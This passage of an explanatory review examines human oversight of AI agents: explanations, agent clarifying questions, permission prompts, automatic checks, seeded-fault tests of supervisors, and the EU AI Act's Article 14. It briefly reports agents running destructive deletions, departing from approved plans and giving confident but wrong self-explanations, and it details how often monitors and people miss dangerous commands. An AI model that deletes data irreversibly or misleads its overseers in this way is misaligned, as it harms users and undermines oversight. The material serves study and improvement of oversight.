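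A behaviour description is a short statement of how an AI system performs on one kind of case, such as "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 online workers, who looked for fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weak spots.

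Each person labelled 30 items. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but only 3 of the 10 items from two groups it often got wrong, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers. The descriptions appeared only with these 10 items and gave the AI's accuracy on the group, which was 40% or 20%.

On the reviews and the birds, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate overall than people without any AI. But they were not significantly more accurate, on any of the three tasks, than people who saw only the AI's answers. The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers, where the AI's mistakes misled people who saw its answers without a description. People with a description and people working alone both did better, so the description mainly offset the harm from the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

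Participants made little use of the warnings about fake reviews. There were only two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared would have been right 7 times out of 10. But the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it.

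Descriptions may also make people trust the AI more on items that have no description. Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the overall gain to this added trust, which helped in their experiment because the AI was right on about 95% of those items. In practice, a missing description may only mean that nobody has found the weakness yet.

### Training people on a system's weak spots

Training can teach people to recognise an AI's weak areas before they start work. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) reports an experiment in which 150 online workers either answered questions about short passages themselves or handed the questions to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

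One group of 50 people first worked through nine examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. They then answered 15 questions without feedback. Another 50 people had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

The trained group scored 58.2 and the untrained group 57.6 on a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, so the trained group did about as well without seeing the AI's answers. They scored 10 points higher on questions they answered themselves but 7 points lower on those they gave to the AI, so they had learned better when to rely on themselves than when to rely on the AI.

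Only 25 of the 50 trained people wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those with accurate rules did not always follow them, but they scored about 9 points higher than the rest. They may have been more careful workers from the start.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software find the weak areas and describe them in words, because so many people had drawn the wrong conclusion. Trainees judged an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, then read a description of the area, such as driving on a clear highway at night. They also saw how accurate people and the AI were in that area, and repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

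The new training helped people detect traffic lights in blurred photographs. People using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without training and 82.6% with it, and those with training also decided faster. People given simpler training, without the descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for training in general than for the descriptions.

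On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about 75% with or without the new training. This may be because people working alone got only 53% right, compared with 73% for the AI. Knowing that the AI was likely to be wrong would not have given them the right answer. On-screen advice about when to use the AI, without training, seemed to lower accuracy on these questions to 70%, though the drop could be due to chance.

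An agent's supervisor has the advantage of being able to stop a run or ask for evidence without knowing the right answer. But all these experiments used single answers with fixed weak areas. An agent's failures can also depend on the particular run, such as which state file is in the folder, and Grigorev could not have learned which file was there from general training.

### Explanations as an aid to prediction

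Most tests have found that explanations do little to help people predict a system. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted how a model would classify film reviews, or whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They first studied examples of the model's answers and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The model was wrong often enough in the test that students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

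The best result came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to the model's answer. It raised students' accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% across all students. Another method, which compares a case with typical examples, helped students predict how altering a case would change the model's answer. These were the only two clear gains among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor test of its usefulness.

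*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested explanations under more favorable conditions, letting participants change the examples during training and see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. Participants still predicted the model's answers only slightly better than by guessing, with or without explanations. This was true even of linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which many researchers consider easy to understand.

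Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which people may find more convincing. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700.

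The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But one participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth say that explanations improve prediction, but confidence rose much more than accuracy, which could leave a supervisor less inclined to check.

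Researchers increasingly use AI models in place of people in these tests. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved AI judges' accuracy by an average of about 15 to 30 percentage points, compared with 2 for people. The AI judges agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can make their predictions without using the explanation. An explanation's success in a test with AI judges is therefore weak evidence that it would help a human supervisor.

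Even AI predictors do not always benefit from explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five of them on two language models' accounts of their own unusual behaviour and found that the accounts did not improve predictions. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

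Some explanations do help people. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, saliency maps helped people with an image classifier's errors. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the supervisor a reason for doubt that they can check for themselves.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that detects its own uncertainty can ask the user before acting, so the user doesn't have to predict when to step in. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software vendor Cosmic reports that on those complex tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

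Anthropic had a Claude model classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

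Some of these stops require no foresight, such as when an agent can't continue without a password. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

If an agent asks questions more often on complex tasks, that shows only that it can tell hard tasks from easy ones. A supervisor also needs it to ask in the particular runs that would otherwise fail. To measure this, researchers would need a hit rate and a false alarm rate for the agent's questions, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

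*CONTRA* (2026) reports that when coding agents decide for themselves what to ask, they often miss necessary questions or ask about things the user has already told them. It describes a method that collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the code does. If a user asks for a program that deletes old accounts, the method would keep "How old?" because the answer changes which accounts are deleted, and drop a question about the program's name. In tests with four coding agents, the method chose questions better than the alternatives, and it found more of the necessary ones than Claude Code did. The tests measured only the choice of questions, so they do not show how many failures a real user's answers would have prevented.

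Asking a person also helps only if the person answers well. Grigorev overruled his agent's good advice to keep the new website separate, and later let its destroy command go ahead. An agent can also be confident and wrong, and then it has no reason to ask.

### Fewer and clearer decisions

Asking people for fewer judgments can also help. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agents, lists the actions that need permission: running shell commands, editing files, and reading files outside the agent's starting folder. These rules depend on the type of action, so a harmless test and a database deletion can produce the same kind of prompt.

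Approval could instead depend on whether the user can undo the action. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the developer who answers 200 prompts a day, fewer than two would need approval. Spending five minutes on each would take about eight minutes a day, far less than reading every prompt carefully.

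This would work only if someone could reliably tell which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's estimate comes from a Claude model that judged each action from its immediate context. But whether a deletion is permanent can depend on facts outside that context, such as whether the command also removes the backups or, in PocketOS's case, whether the agent used Railway's website or its programming interface. A cautious rule would count an action as irreversible until someone confirmed they could undo it. The rule would also need to cover leaks, because a user can't take back a password an agent has sent to someone else.

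Anthropic argues against laws or standards that would require people to approve every action, because such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells an agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the testers' low catch rate in its later experiment supports the argument. Some actions may still need a person's approval.

Reviewing a plan also replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Because agents often depart from their plans, software could compare each action with the approved plan and alert the person only to important departures. Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. This makes related changes easier to judge, but the person sees irreversible changes too late to prevent them.

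### Supervising the automatic check

Automatic checks can handle many of the remaining actions, and in Anthropic's experiment they caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues would use them for properties that require no judgment, such as whether a file lies outside the project. A person would still decide what the agent is for, what it may touch and whether an unusual action is worth the risk. A check can detect that a command deletes data, but it may not be able to determine whether the user wants that.

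Someone also has to supervise the check. Suppose an agent runs 50,000 commands a year, 50 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the others. Both percentages are Anthropic's, though the 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the check.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 44.5 | 200 | 244.5 |
| Allowed | 5.5 | 49,750 | 49,755.5 |

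A person could easily review the blocked commands, about one each working day. Most would be harmless, so the person might start to override the check by habit. Dangerous commands that the check missed are harder to find, because they make up only about one in 9,000 allowed commands. A reviewer who sampled 500 allowed commands would have about a 5% chance of seeing one.

People would probably add little protection as a second check during the run. Anthropic's testers rejected very few of the dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed. The flight-simulator experiments also suggest that people look less carefully when a routine seems to work consistently. An organisation therefore needs a separate way to test the automatic check, and limits that still work when the automatic check fails, such as narrow permissions and protected backups.

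### Working as a team with the system

Tsamados and colleagues propose human–machine teaming as an alternative to purely corrective supervision. Under this approach, people and AI systems share the work and change who does what as the situation changes, instead of keeping fixed roles as worker and supervisor.

Teaming requires the person and the system to share an understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits, and to communicate in both directions. The system should report its confidence, its problems and any action it is about to take, and it should learn of changes on the human side, such as operator fatigue. In Grigorev's case, the agent might have announced that it was about to replace the new state file with the old one and asked whether the old file described anything still in use.

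Tsamados and colleagues wrote a conceptual review and did not run a trial. Endsley and Kiris found that people who keep more control lose less awareness, which gives the proposal some indirect support. But their navigation task was simpler than supervising an AI agent, and keeping more control also means doing more of the work.

The proposal also depends on abilities that many AI systems lack. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that a shared picture is particularly hard to achieve with large general-purpose models, because people can't easily interpret or predict them. These models also have trouble recognising their own limits. Teaming therefore still depends on good prediction, since a person who doesn't know what a teammate will do can't divide the work well. Most research on teaming has studied how to improve performance, not how to keep people in control.

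### Pauses, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose adding pauses that make people think before they approve an action. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" At important points, the agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

The experiment with nurses gives some reason to expect that recording a decision first would help, because misleading AI estimates made participants worse at cases they could judge well alone. However, the experiment did not test this remedy. If pauses came too often, people could answer them as automatically as they answer permission prompts. Users might also switch the pauses off, since Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

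Other proposals are for employers, who could enforce breaks, divide long sessions into shifts, and rotate people between tasks or between working with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, training in spotting plausible errors, and assigning review to people who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved. Employers should also set productivity targets that do not penalise people for taking time to check.

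These measures address real problems, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them, and some could have only a limited effect. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still miss most of them if breaks fully restored their attention. Rotating supervisors can also create a problem, because the next supervisor, like Bainbridge's plant operators, has to learn what has happened so far.

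The evidence for practicing skills without AI is mixed. Programmers with better Python skills fixed more silent defects, but better players of the lunar lander game were more confident in their predictions without being detectably more accurate. Such practice may therefore help people repair an agent's work more than it helps them foresee its failures. Supervisors may also need to practice forecasting runs and see the result after each one, although the image classifier's users and the strategy game's players did not improve much with feedback.

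Organisations could also watch for signs that supervision is weakening, such as reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such records to judge staff, and that reviewers may try to improve the measure instead of their supervision. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software records reading time could leave the window open for longer.

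### Matching remedies to problems

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour descriptions | Poor prediction | Tested with people; clear help with one group of errors, but no significant overall gain over AI answers alone |
| Training in a system's weak areas | Poor prediction | Tested with people; helped with traffic lights but not multiple-choice questions |
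| Explanations | Poor prediction | Tested repeatedly; mostly small or no gains, sometimes with higher confidence |
| Questions from the agent | Unclear instructions, poor prediction | Usage data and tests of question choice; no measure of failures prevented |
| Plan review | Late, purely corrective supervision | Usage data show that people change plans; no measure of how many dangers they catch |
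| Approval only for irreversible actions | Limited attention | Plausible from usage data; no direct test |
| Automatic checks | Limited attention, speed | Far more dangerous commands caught than by people, in one company's experiment |
| Human–machine teaming | Late, purely corrective supervision | Proposal with indirect support |
| Deliberate pauses | Hasty approval, undue influence of the AI's answer | Proposal with indirect support |
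| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Fatigue | Proposal; breaks alone would probably leave most misses |
| Practice without AI | Loss of skill | Proposal; mixed indirect evidence |

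## Testing whether supervision works

An organisation that adopts one of these remedies still has to find out whether its supervisors prevent harm. Job descriptions and approval logs are easy to obtain but are weak evidence. A job description shows only that someone is responsible for watching the system. An approval log shows how often supervisors approved actions, but not whether they rejected the right ones. The approval rates of Claude Code's users have the same limitation.

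Dissanayake and colleagues separate what supervisors believe about their checking, what they do, and what they achieve. Their silent-defect experiment measured each of these:

| Dimension | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How well do supervisors think they checked? | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural oversight | What did they do to check? | Records of code inspection, extra tests, questions to the agent and similar actions |
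| Effective oversight | Did they find and correct the fault? | Whether they resolved the seeded defect |

Most people who missed a defect were confident and had done some extra checking, so neither confidence nor extra checking is good evidence of effective oversight. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more useful. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not tend to check more. A supervisor who feels less thorough than usual therefore has a reason to look again, but a manager can't use these ratings to compare supervisors.

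Sensors did no better. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. The watch data did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute than those who missed it (147 versus 167). Among the 16 who resolved one defect and missed another, the pattern was reversed. An employer who used eye tracking to find inattentive supervisors could easily pick the wrong people.

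### A seeded-fault test

Organisations can directly measure how well their oversight works by planting faults and counting how many their supervisors catch in time. Such a test could have six steps.

1. **List the failures that matter.** Past incidents, near misses and irreversible actions are good places to start. For a coding agent, the list might include deleting live data, exposing a password and miscalculating customers' bills. The testers should decide in advance what counts as catching each one.

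2. **Ask for predictions before the result is known.** Supervisors give each run a probability of failure. The testers then average (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If 10% of runs fail, someone who always answers "10%" scores 0.09, so only a lower score shows any ability to tell one run from another. Making a forecast may also make people more careful, so the testers should seed most faults in runs without one.

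3. **Insert the faults safely.** For a permission prompt, testers can change only the displayed command, as Anthropic did. Faults in finished work belong in a copy that nobody can release. Supervisors should know that tests take place, but not when. Someone who knows where the faults are must be available, in case a supervisor reacts to one by shutting down a real service.

4. **Count false alarms as well as hits.** Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A supervisor corrects 25 of the errors but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions, or about 29. There are now about 54 wrong decisions, more than without supervision.

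5. **Record when each intervention came.** A seeded fault does no harm, so the testers have to work out when a real one would have taken effect. If supervisors notice 10 of 20 seeded deletions, but four of them only after the data would have gone, they have caught 50% and prevented 30%. The testers should also check that the stop command works.

6. **Repeat the test late in long sessions.** The testers should choose the times at random. Otherwise, a difference between early and late results may only reflect differences between the people or tasks.

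Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for supervision. The first is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and the second is to detect its errors. The third is synergy, in which supervisors correct errors and leave good work unchanged, so that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To test for synergy, an organisation also needs to know how well the AI and the person each perform alone.

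### How many faults are enough

The catch rate in a test is only an estimate of how well supervisors would do in the long run. If p is the share caught and n the number of faults, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table compares a small test with Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands.

| | 10 caught of 20 | 143 caught of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 13.6% |
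| Margin of error | ±21.9 points | ±2.1 points |
| Approximate 95% interval | 28% to 72% | 11.5% to 15.7% |

After the small test, the supervisor's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over a quarter to nearly three-quarters. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many faults. If the catch rate is near 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 faults and one of 5 points takes about 384. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one during the testers' sessions, an organisation would need more than 100 faults early in the sessions and as many again late in them.

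The formula is unreliable when the catch rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a supervisor catches all 20 faults, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a true miss rate of 14% is still plausible, just as a 14% failure rate was for an AI system that passed 20 trials.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Anthropic's 1,053 results each came from a different person. But if four supervisors each see five faults, one careless supervisor can miss all five, so the uncertainty about supervisors in general is larger than the formula gives for 20 faults.

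The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of faults, which can affect the result more. In the silent-defect experiment, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task, so testers should report results for each kind of fault separately. The narrow interval around 13.6% applies only to Anthropic's testers and the kind of command they saw.

### Faults that come too often

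Collecting 100 results quickly is easy if every second run contains a fault, but supervisors who expect faults are readier to call something a failure. Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 1.5 and chooses the threshold that gives the fewest wrong judgments. The same skill then produces very different hit rates:

| Share of runs that fail | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
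| 5% | 11% | 0.3% |

If half the runs in a test had faults, this supervisor would look about seven times as good at catching failures as they would be at work. Real supervisors don't calculate their thresholds, and most would accept extra false alarms to avoid a serious failure, but they would still have less reason to suspect any given run when failures are rare. Reporting d′ alongside the hit rate helps, because a change of threshold alone does not affect d′. But frequent faults may also make people pay more attention, which would raise d′.

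A better method is to spread the faults over many people and weeks. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a seeded fault, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day will see about one a week, and 24 developers will together see about 100 in a month. But if only one real command in 100,000 is dangerous, the seeded faults are still 100 times as common as the real ones, so the measured catch rate is probably too high.

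Telling supervisors about each fault they missed would also change the result. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did much better after they had seen how their first solutions performed. An organisation that wants a measurement should hold back the results until the end, but it can reveal them at once if it wants to train its supervisors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that practice with a system's errors helps people spot them later.

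### Finding out why supervision fails

A low catch rate does not explain itself. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective if, and only if, four conditions hold:

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The supervisor can change the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | The supervisor knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The screen hides what a command will delete |
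| Self-control | The supervisor can choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it |
| Fitting intentions | The supervisor wants to reduce the risk | A recruiter must check for unfairness but is judged only on finding the best candidates |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an organisation can't fairly blame a supervisor who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent the harm. They also warn that accountability can backfire, because supervisors who have to write a report every time they overrule the system may accept a doubtful output to avoid writing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more motivating and satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, though designers can't rule out bad ones.

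Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into more practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, whether supervisors can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether supervisors have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether there is an action that would work in time.

These questions help locate a failure. The drivers who hit an object while looking at it had the information and noticed it, but most did not conclude that they had to act. A brighter warning light might not have changed that. In PocketOS's nine-second deletion, nobody could realistically intervene once the command had started, so better training in reading the screen would not have helped.

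Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring and found that two people shared the supervision, so each might leave a problem to the other. A test that presented faults to only one of them would have missed this risk.

Supervision still needs to be tested, even when it seems to meet the conditions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because it depends on the situation. A supervisor might have a working stop button, good training and good intentions, and still miss most failures. Often, the only way to tell whether they know enough is to measure the share of failures they catch.

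### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of this rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* sets out its aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

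The article lists five things supervisors must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares these requirements with the experimental evidence.

| What supervisors must be able to do | What people have managed |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | They learned simple patterns of failure, but not scattered ones, and predicted an AI's lunar landings poorly |
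| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI | Developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations often raised confidence more than accuracy |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They blocked about 60% of an agent's unrequested actions when decisions were few and clear, but nursing students often followed misleading estimates |
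| Intervene, or stop the system safely | They could stop slow processes, but often reacted too late to fast ones |

Several of these duties are easier to meet than they sound. A provider might meet the duty to make supervisors aware of over-reliance with a warning and a training course, but a supervisor who is aware of it can still rely too much on the system. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing a concrete demand, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and for naming only one of many psychological biases. The list also requires supervisors to understand the system's output but does not mention its input.

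The general duty is stricter. Sterz and colleagues read the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" as setting a minimum level of effectiveness. But the article sets no catch rate, and a court might have to decide whether the supervision was good enough even if a provider had followed the official technical standards. A seeded-fault test would give the court evidence for that decision. The organisation using the system also has duties, including choosing supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

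The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the text that DATUREX reproduces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have verified it separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch 75%, but the second check adds much less if they tend to miss the same ones.

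None of this applies yet. The legal guide *Article 14* reports that the wording has not changed since the EU adopted it, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
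|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it is an agent, so Article 14 would not apply to most of the coding sessions researchers have studied.

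### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Some critics think rules like Article 14 do too little good and also cause harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, court rulings and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven, including the EU's draft AI Act, called for meaningful human input.

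Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites evidence that people still rely too much on a system after training and explicit instructions to verify its output.

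The second objection is that the rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame when those systems fail. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system. Green argues that officials can take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the person who was supposed to check it.

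Sterz and colleagues offer the best reply. They accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which people did find automated errors, and to designs that help. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this made people more accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to reject all human oversight because some arrangements fail. Green also mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, which supports this reply.

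The reply weakens the first objection more than the second. People can supervise well under some conditions, so a general claim that they can't is too strong. But requiring a supervisor without checking for those conditions can still give false reassurance. Even a perfect supervisor would not make an unjust use of AI acceptable. Green's example is police surveillance, which could do more harm if it became more accurate.

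Green's criticism applies only to having people judge an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them, not to limiting a system's permissions beforehand or reviewing its record later. Green also does not want algorithms to decide alone. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can supervise it. The experiments would start with members of the public and continue with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

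Sterz and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also warn against legally requiring "effective" oversight without defining it. Article 14 does not explicitly require a test of how many failures supervisors catch. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying the article, and these could recommend such a test.
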